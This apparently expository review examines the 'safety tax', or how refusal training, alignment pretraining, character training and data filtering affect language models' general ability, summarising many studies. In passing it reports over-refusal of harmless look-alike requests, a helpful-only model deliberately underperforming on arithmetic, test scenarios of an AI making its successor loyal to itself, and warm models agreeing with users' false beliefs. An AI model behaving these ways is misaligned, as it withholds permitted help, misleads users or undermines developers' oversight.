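Developers use refusal training to stop a model from doing some things it can do, so any loss of ability on ordinary tasks has no benefit. In the worst published results, training on about 1,000 examples of refusals removed most of a reasoning model's ability to do mathematics. Newer methods cause far less loss, apparently because much of the damage comes from the form of the examples and how the model learns from them.

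### From the alignment tax to the safety tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a concern that alignment might impose a "tax" by making models weaker. They first tested this without refusal training, by placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each question and comparing scores with and without them. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations lowered small models' scores but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, they slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though changing the question format affected scores much more.

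Three months later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues measured the alignment tax in trained models. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using RL, with rewards based on people's preferences. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But in its basic form, this training lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French.

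Mixing updates on pretraining text into the RL training, a form of replay, reduced all these losses and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a version of SQuAD and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Ouyang and his co-authors worried that if alignment greatly reduced general ability, developers would have a reason to use unaligned models.

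### What refusals did to three reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusal training in reasoning models, whereas InstructGPT's training was mostly about following instructions. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on worked reasoning. That fine-tuning had also made the model less safe. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions, compared with 16.7% for the Qwen model.

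Huang's group then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs, trying two kinds of data. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thinking text and a flat refusal. SafeChain has long thinking text from a DeepSeek reasoning model before the answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
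| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three reasoning tests than the Qwen model had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the three scores by 7.1 points on average. The drop on AIME is only three questions out of 30, but the drop on MATH-500 is a net 21 out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance.

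The group repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. Both lost about 15 points after DirectRefusal training. After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B lost 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point with the same training, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

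All three models descend from the same Qwen model. The experiment also lacks a control trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short answers, so it can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from that of learning to be brief. This matters because Shi and colleagues' chat models lost 28 points on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on short answers about engineering and biomedicine, with no refusals.

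### Safety training that costs little

Safety training does not always reduce general performance much, though *Safety Tax* is sometimes read as showing that it does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" bring. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), however, preference-based safety training left the general performance of three small chat models almost unchanged. Llama-2's MMLU score moved from 46.90% to 46.88% with one method and 46.89% with another, and Mistral's fell by at most 0.4 points.

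Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, come closer to the control that Huang's experiment lacked by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-2-7B with and without safety data. The safety data lowered the average score on general tests from 45.3% to 43.8%. It also made attacks meant to elicit harmful answers less effective, with their success rate falling from 39.7% to 26.0%. When all the training examples contained step-by-step reasoning, the general scores differed by only 0.3 points (44.4% and 44.1%), while the safety data cut the attacks' success rate from 28.5% to 7.6%.

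These are averages for one old model, and the loss in general ability isn't always small. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small model trained for safety by RL, lost 9% on MMLU and 10.6 points on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over several turns. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but it doesn't always prevent a safety tax.

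### Refusals in the model's own words

SafeChain, whose thinking text came from a DeepSeek model, did little harm to the DeepSeek model. Huang's group therefore conjectured that safety data do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself. This fits the evidence that forgetting tends to grow as training data get further from the base model's outputs. DirectRefusal examples are about as far from those outputs as they can be. A reasoning model normally works at length before it answers, and DirectRefusal trains it to give one short thought and a stock refusal. Nothing in the data shows that a mathematics question still needs long working, so the habit of thinking briefly can spread to mathematics.

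The DeepSeek result is weak evidence by itself, since SafeChain also changed that model's safety very little. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before fine-tuning the model as usual, they had it rewrite the thinking text and answer of each safety example in its own words. They kept the original if a rewrite was too long or contained comments about the task.

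The experiment used s1.1-7B and three sets of about 1,000 examples each. Two of the sets are STAR-1, which contains varied deliberation based on a written safety policy, and R1-ACT, which follows a fixed three-step structure. The general score averages results on GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The safety score averages results on three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data | General score, original data | General score, rewritten data | Safety score, original data | Safety score, rewritten data |
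|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on the general tests and 38.3 on safety. Rewriting the data preserved much of its general ability, but its general score still fell by 9 to 16 points. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the general score of the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original data and to 60.1 with the rewritten data.

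In another experiment, Xie's group kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share rewritten by the model itself from none to all. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers stayed closer to those it gave before safety training. This is good evidence that the wording of the refusals matters, but it doesn't establish that the wording has to be the model's own. Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, where the original thinking text is a template, and only a little with STAR-1, where it already varies. The benefit might therefore come mainly from replacing the template with more varied text. Having a different model do the rewriting would distinguish between the two explanations.

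The test results are open to some doubt. Xie's group allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, which is short for a reasoning model. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4 of the Qwen chat model it came from, so the test conditions probably penalised long thinking. It is also unclear how much damage ordinary refusal training does. Huang's and Xie's groups describe the same training settings for DirectRefusal on s1.1-32B, and both found a GPQA score of about 35.4, but Huang's group reports 48.8 on MATH-500 and Xie's reports 74.4.

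One of the paper's comparisons is plainly unfair. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA, which adds a low-rank adapter to a compressed copy of the model. With rewritten data, the model scored 98.7 on safety and 59.2 on the general tests, avoiding the tax entirely. With the original data, it scored the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests, so that adapter had apparently learned nothing. The successful run is promising, but an adapter that had learned from the original data might have done just as well. The successful run used a fifth of the learning rate of the other runs, and a low learning rate can prevent much forgetting by itself.

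### Steering updates away from general ability

Another approach keeps the safety data unchanged but alters what the model learns from them. It depends on refusal and reasoning being at least partly separable inside the network, for which Hu and colleagues found some support. In Llama and Mistral chat models, they switched off the attention heads that carried the most information about whether an answer to a reasoning question was true. Simple classifiers fitted to the remaining heads then did barely better than chance on the reasoning questions, but still separated safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly. This evidence is only suggestive, because separating safe from unsafe answers is a far easier task.

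Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, developed a method called OGPSA that uses gradient projection. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, which describes how the loss (the training error) would change if each weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss on some general task and Δ is a small change in the weights, that loss changes by about g · Δ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. When the sum is zero, the step leaves the general task roughly unaffected. OGPSA enforces this as follows:

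1. Compute the gradient of the loss on small sets of general examples. The main experiments use one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples each.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on, and drop any that nearly repeat another.
3. Compute the safety gradient g from the refusal data, as in ordinary training.
4. Subtract the part of g that lies along the general directions: g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.
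5. Move the weights a small step against g′ instead of g.
6. Recompute the general directions every few steps, because they shift as the weights change.

A network with two weights might have one general direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and a safety gradient g = (1, −2). Their dot product g · u is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step against g changes the weights by (−0.1, 0.2) and raises the general loss by about 0.1. OGPSA instead uses g′ = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). The step becomes (−0.16, 0.12), and the predicted change in the general loss is −0.096 + 0.096 = 0. The gradient's length falls from 2.24 to 2.0, so most of the safety signal remains.

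The guarantee holds only for very small steps and only for the general examples used, so an ability that none of those examples represents gets no direct protection. When Sun's group protected only helpfulness in a Qwen model, the model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, compared with 3.3% before safety training. Protecting the truthfulness direction as well brought the score back up to 3.4%.

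The main experiments used 10,000 safety examples to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are chat models rather than reasoning models. The table covers the longest training, SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table's figures average the published scores on four safety tests and six general ones, including MMLU, GPQA and IFEval.

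| Training | Llama: safety | Llama: general | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| With low-rank adapters | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| With weight averaging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| With replay | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| With OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

OGPSA matched ordinary training on safety, and general ability fell by only 1.4 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen. Weight averaging and replay preserved about as much general ability but lost much of the safety gain. Low-rank adapters made the loss of general ability worse, so the good QLoRA result on s1.1-7B may not hold for other models and settings.

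The competing methods may have had room to improve. The paper tests replay with only one mixture, half general examples and half safety examples, and a smaller share of general examples might have kept more of the safety gain. The paper's summary measure, "Avg. Gain", also exaggerates OGPSA's advantage. It is the mean relative change over all ten safety and general tests, so tests with very low starting scores dominate it. For Qwen, it rises from 33.98% to 42.74% with OGPSA. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of those 8.8 points, although accuracy on that test differs by only 2.5 percentage points (0.5% versus 3.0%).

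Smaller Qwen2.5 models, down to 0.5 billion parameters, mostly showed the same pattern. Training with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes for replay.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used RL, so the model learned from its own answers rather than someone else's refusals. After a short round of SFT on 100 harmful prompts, the model received separate rewards for recognising a harmful request in its thinking text, keeping both thinking and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering something useful alongside a refusal. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but another language model, GPT-4o, assigned the scores using written guidelines, which is a much less certain check than comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

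The training mixed these prompts with problems in mathematics, coding and other fields. SAVeR² also used a one-sided gradient projection, which corrects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient from the reasoning problems. OGPSA instead removes all overlap between the safety gradient and the general directions, even when the safety step would have helped general ability.

The researchers trained three DeepSeek reasoning models and compared the results with those from plain GRPO, in which the reward was based on a single judgement of whether the response was safe. The general average covers two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU.

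| Model | General: before | General: GRPO | General: SAVeR² | Safety: before | Safety: GRPO | Safety: SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.7 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 78.6 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 82.1 | 94.3 |

SAVeR² kept average scores within about 1.5 points of the original models', but scores on some individual tests changed more. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. The group also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the only general-ability test in that comparison is MMLU, where the model's score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

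Plain GRPO is perhaps the more informative result because it lowered scores by only 1 to 4 points, even with no protection for general ability. The reasoning models trained on DirectRefusal lost far more. The starting models and tests differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of RL with SFT.

SAVeR² also had an advantage over the competing safety methods because its safety training included mathematics and coding problems. This practice could hide a loss of reasoning ability by raising scores that safety training lowered. The right control would be the same model trained on the same reasoning problems without the safety rewards. The published ablations, which used the 7-billion-parameter model, suggest that the projection contributes little. Removing it lowered MATH-500 from 93.1 to 90.6 and LiveCodeBench from 33.7 to 32.5, a difference of two problems on LiveCodeBench.

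No two of the three approaches were tested on the same models, so they can't be ranked. Together the tests cover Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, and each approach showed a benefit. Moving safety training to an earlier stage may also help, since *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports safety gains with no loss of general ability in two small Qwen3 models.

### Unwilling or unable

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request that it could answer. This is a different failure from losing the ability to answer, though the person asking gets no answer in either case. The difference matters to developers because over-refusal calls for better examples of which requests to refuse, while lost reasoning may call for different training altogether.

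SAVeR² measured over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives average rates for versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| R1-ACT | 49.0 | 78.8 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7 | 99.0 |
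| SAVeR² with harmless look-alikes in training | 22.3 | 96.0 |

The plain version of SAVeR² refused nearly half of the prompts, though they are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often a model would refuse everyday questions. Its safety scores match those in the main results, so the reassuring general scores evidently come from this version too. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training halved the refusals, but the main comparison doesn't include general scores for the improved version, so it doesn't show whether a developer could get both fewer refusals and good general ability in one model.

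Xie and colleagues found that the training mix had a similar effect. s1.1-7B answered 81% of harmless test prompts after training on the full R1-ACT data, which include harmless requests, but 44% after training on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful. Those ten examples raised its safety score from 38.3 to 88.4, which suggests that the model could already recognise harm and needed little training to act on it.

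Over-refusal can look like lost ability on a benchmark, because a refusal earns no marks. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* describes an example in which a separate monitor steers a finished model. The small MMLU losses were concentrated in law and medicine, where the monitor treated exam questions as real requests for professional advice.

The same confusion may affect the most dramatic figures for the safety tax. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 81.4 to 10.2. Xie's group compared the model's mathematics answers before and after the training and found little overlap in wording. They attribute this to stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". If those phrases appeared in the mathematics answers, part of the apparent loss of reasoning was refusal. Counting the refusals among the wrong answers would show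 how much. Brief retraining, which exposed hidden knowledge in earlier forgetting experiments, would also show this.

### The missing comparison at the frontier

Small open models are a poor guide to the safety tax in leading commercial models, whose developers mix safety data with far more general training. Measuring the tax in a commercial model would require two versions that differ only in safety training. Developers have something close to such a pair in the released model and a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request, which they use to test for dangerous skills that the released version would refuse to demonstrate.

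*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) compares helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with the released models on behaviour such as refusals, flattery and harmful values, but not on general benchmarks. Its results also show that a helpful-only model is an imperfect control. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 was much more likely than the released version to deliberately do badly at simple arithmetic when its instructions set a goal that good results would endanger. Removing refusals by further training evidently changes other behaviour too.

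OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design. The researchers added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty to an ordinary RL run, and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of compute. The model trained with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, but these concern alignment, safety and health. The announcement gives no scores for mathematics, coding or general knowledge, where a loss of general ability would appear.

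OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives average scores on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% for the pretrained model and 74.0% after RL from human feedback. But that RL taught the model to be helpful as well as to refuse, so a gain from one part of the training could have hidden a loss from the other. No frontier laboratory appears to have published general benchmark scores for both a released model and a version trained only to be helpful, so there is no public measurement of how safety training affects the general ability of frontier models.

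## Training on texts and principles about how an AI should behave

Besides training a model to refuse some requests, a developer can try to shape its character. One method is to add texts about well-behaved AIs to its early training data, and another is to fine-tune it to act on written principles. In published experiments, the average loss on general tests ranges from nothing to about 5 points. Most researchers trained each version only once, so it is often unclear whether teaching the model these values caused the loss.

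### Adding documents about AIs to the corpus

Web text contains a lot of discussion of AIs that deceive people or escape control, and a model trained on it may learn to expect an AI to act that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text from the DCLM collection, then mid-trained them on another 50 billion tokens, including 1 billion of multiple-choice questions.

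The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, written by a Claude model, that put an AI in a difficult position and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly.

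Some models were trained on the good-AI or bad-AI documents throughout pretraining and mid-training, where the documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Others were trained on 500 million tokens of them during mid-training only, or in a short extra stage afterwards, mixed with an equal amount of replayed text. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers.

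The table gives the results in per cent. The general scores come from the fine-tuned models, and the averages are calculated from the seven published scores.

| Test | No added documents | Good AIs, throughout | Good AIs, mid-training | Good AIs, extra stage | Bad AIs, throughout | Bad AIs, mid-training | Bad AIs, extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers before fine-tuning | 44.7 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 73.5 |
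| Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | 33.5 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 20.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 | 51 | 53 | 52 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 84 | 85 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 | 37 | 36 | 38 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 65 | 62 | 62 |
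| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| CUTE (handling letters in words) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| General average | 49.3 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 47.9 | 48.9 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training cut misaligned answers after fine-tuning from 31.3% to 7.1% on the 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, so memorised scenarios don't explain the whole effect. Each question offers two actions in an imagined situation, so the results don't measure how the model acts in real ones.

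### Benchmark by benchmark

Tice and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 4 points and describe MMLU and IFEval scores as largely unchanged. IFEval scores were largely unchanged, but MMLU fell from 53 to 47 in both of the models trained late on the good-AI documents. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a 6-point drop is far too large to be sampling error.

The model whose training included good-AI documents throughout lost 11 points each on ARC Easy and PIQA, 5 on GSM8K and only 2 on MMLU. The drops on ARC Easy and PIQA make up more than two-thirds of its total loss. PIQA offers two options per question, so the model's score of 55 is only 5 points above what guessing would give. Its scores on PopQA and CUTE hardly changed, though its PopQA score could not have fallen far from 11.

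Bad-AI documents lowered PIQA scores almost exactly as much as good-AI documents at each of the three points in training. The drop therefore probably comes from something the two sets share, such as their artificial style, rather than from the values they teach. The MMLU results suggest otherwise, because bad-AI documents added late in training left those scores almost unchanged.

For another set of models, the researchers first used word lists to remove most discussion of AI from the corpus. Adding good-AI documents throughout training then left PIQA at 66 and MMLU at 53, but GSM8K fell to 24, compared with 35 for the filtered corpus alone. Adding them late lowered MMLU by only 1 point. Similar documents seemed to damage physical common sense in one run and arithmetic in another, so much of the damage may be random variation between runs. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers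 could not afford to repeat the runs to measure that variation.

### Separating the values from the extra text

Tice's group suggest two explanations for the losses. One is that DCLM's developers had tuned it on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding any other text could move the mix away from what suited those tests. The large drops were on those four tests, which fits this explanation. But the new documents were only about 1% of the data and didn't replace any of the original text. Filtering out discussion of AI changed far more of the data, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining text with repeats of the rest, yet scores on the four tests fell by only 3 points in total. The repeats came from the same tuned collection, however, so the comparison is only moderate evidence against the explanation.

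The other possible explanation suggested is that the models trained on the documents throughout also received the rest of their data in a different order. This can't explain the 6-point MMLU losses in the models trained on the documents late, because those models started from the same pretrained model as the baseline.

Two more kinds of training run would help to separate these explanations from a real loss of ability caused by the values. One would shuffle the original corpus and add nothing. The other would add the same number of documents, written by the same models and placed at the same points, but about choices with no moral content, such as choosing between two ways to repair a bicycle. Researchers would need to repeat both kinds from several random starting points. Any loss larger than the loss in these runs would be due to the values, or at least to text about them.

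The bad-AI models are a partial substitute, since their documents cover the same scenarios. The good-AI models scored lower than the bad-AI models by an average of 1.3 points when the documents ran throughout training, 0.7 in mid-training and 1.4 in the extra stage. They scored lower than the baseline by 4.6, 2.1 and 1.9 points. But comparing the good-AI and bad-AI models leaves out any loss that all documents about AI conduct cause.

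### The same approach in larger models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world where AI dispatchers assign trading jobs. In some documents the dispatchers follow an egalitarian charter, and in others they maximise profit. They trained control models on an equal quantity of unrelated text. MMLU scores were largely unchanged, and IFEval scores were slightly lower with either set of values, so the small loss doesn't seem specific to the charter.

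A small change to the fine-tuning data largely undid the values. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples where the charter and profit agreed. It followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, this fell to 13%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. After the same reasoning training, the three did not differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond or on Codeforces programming problems. GPQA-Diamond has so few questions that a loss of a few points could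 go unnoticed, and the reasoning training may have repaired earlier damage.

Most of the benefit had also gone. The good-AI version still did best on questions like those in the documents, but the three versions were indistinguishable on average in tests where they acted as agents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result doesn't show how the documents would work alongside normal safety training. The small loss of general ability is less impressive given this result, since training that leaves behaviour almost unchanged would be unlikely to harm general ability much.

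### Moral lessons in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added lessons about harm in general instead of stories about AIs. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. Other models rewrote moderately harmful passages to add explanations and context. These models also turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles on why the request was wrong.

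The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after a later round of fine-tuning on arithmetic, which often weakens safety training. The general average covers nine tests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance (%) | General average (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8 | 42.8 | 7.0 |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 5.7 |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
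| With refusals and moral lessons also added | 20.0 | 42.9 | 4.7 |

The average score across the nine tests barely changed, but two of the tests could hardly have shown a loss because their scores were near chance. MMLU scores were 27% to 29%, where guessing gives 25%, and scores on a five-option test of common sense were close to the 20% that guessing gives. The GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, or from about 92 correct answers to 62 out of 1,319. That drop is probably more than sampling error, but one poor result among nine tests is weak evidence of a general loss.

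Maini and colleagues got their best safety result, 8.4% harmful compliance, with a model that also learned a special marker for harmful passages. Their table of general scores omits that model, so the claim that the safety gains didn't reduce general ability is based only on the less safe versions.

### Fine-tuning on written principles

Adding principles after pretraining takes much less compute than adding them during it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small chat models to adopt each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and deliberately harmful ones. For each character, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

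In the first stage of training, a larger model answered questions with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered them without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers used SFT to train it on these. Both stages used low-rank adapters.

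They ran general tests on three of the characters. "Flourishing" is candid and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" is gentle and supportive, and "misalignment" hides harm in apparently helpful advice. The table gives averages over MMLU, a harder version of ARC, TruthfulQA (which tests resistance to popular misconceptions), and HellaSwag and Winogrande (which both test common sense).

| Model | Before | Flourishing | Loving | Misalignment |
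|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the harmful character reduced general ability. Its constitution encourages misleading answers, so the training was meant to cause some of its losses. But Llama's score fell on all five tests with both benign characters. With the flourishing character, its MMLU score dropped from 67.4 to 64.1. That drop is probably real for that trained model, even though the published error is 3.3 points, because the usual formula gives an error of only about 0.4 points for a test with 14,000 questions.

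Qwen's average rose mainly because its Winogrande score jumped by more than 10 points. Qwen also gained nearly 8 points on that test when trained on the harmful character, which suggests that the training changed how it handled the questions rather than improving its common sense by giving it good values. Without Winogrande, training on the benign characters lowered Qwen's average by about 1 point. The largest loss on any one test was on TruthfulQA, where Qwen fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one.

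These losses are similar in size to those from adding good-AI documents late in pretraining, though the models and tests differ too much to rank the two. The character tests were also unusually likely to miss losses, because they compared the probabilities of given answers and didn't require the model to write anything. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost almost nothing on MMLU when it was scored this way, even as their written work collapsed. A character that changes how a model writes should affect written work most.

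### Abilities the tests leave out

Maiya's group acknowledge that they did not test programming, creative writing or work as an agent. The other general tests in these experiments mostly consist of short, separate questions, so they provide little evidence about long tasks. For example, training might lower a model's accuracy on each step of a task from 99.5% to 99%. That drop would be hard to detect on most benchmarks, but if the model can't recover from errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps would fall from 61% to 37%.

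Creative range is also largely unmeasured. Maiya's group found that character training made different models more alike. They let each model choose between pairs of traits to express, then ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. These rankings show which traits a model prefers to express, but a model with a strong default manner may still write well in others when asked. To test that, readers would need to judge the quality and variety of many pieces of writing from each model before and after training.

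The evidence about willingness to disagree is better. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on 3,667 responses rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But the warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on questions about facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

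The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. About 4 of those points therefore come from the stated belief, and the rest from errors the warm models made even without it. When users also expressed emotions, the gap was 12.1 points.

To check whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The training used rewritten answers and no constitution, so the result may not carry over to training on principles that value both kindness and honesty.

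Qwen's lower TruthfulQA scores in the character experiment probably reflect a different effect. The flourishing character, which is meant to tell people hard truths, lowered Qwen's score almost as much as the loving one did, and Gemma's score rose slightly with both. A model can evidently become worse at rejecting misconceptions even when its written principles call for candour.

Rewarding honest behaviour directly seems to work better. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried this in an RL experiment where conversations that rewarded good traits made up 5% of the data. In one example, a user asks for an encyclopaedia-style paragraph that presents an unverified airstrike as confirmed. The baseline model described the crater and bomb fragments, while the trained model separated the allegations from what was known. The researchers report that the training did not impair instruction following, although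 results on 3 of their 53 tests of alignment, safety and health got significantly worse.

A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests. The other model's gains therefore came from the behaviour it was rewarded for, not from the subjects of the conversations. Testing both models on mathematics, coding and long tasks would measure how much rewarding that behaviour reduces general ability, with the text held constant.

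## Removing one field of knowledge from the pretraining data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where a clever prompt or further fine-tuning may bring it out. Data filtering, which removes text on the subject before pretraining, is meant to stop the model from learning it. In published experiments, filtering removed between a third and nearly all of the target knowledge that the tests could detect, while scores on unrelated tests barely changed. Performance fell mainly in neighbouring subjects such as biology. But the models were much weaker than today's leading ones, and the tests of neighbouring subjects were fairly easy.

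### How a filter decides what to remove

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to sort by hand, so developers use a classifier to score how likely each document is to cover the unwanted subject. They then remove every document that scores above a threshold. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that this filter catches, and precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

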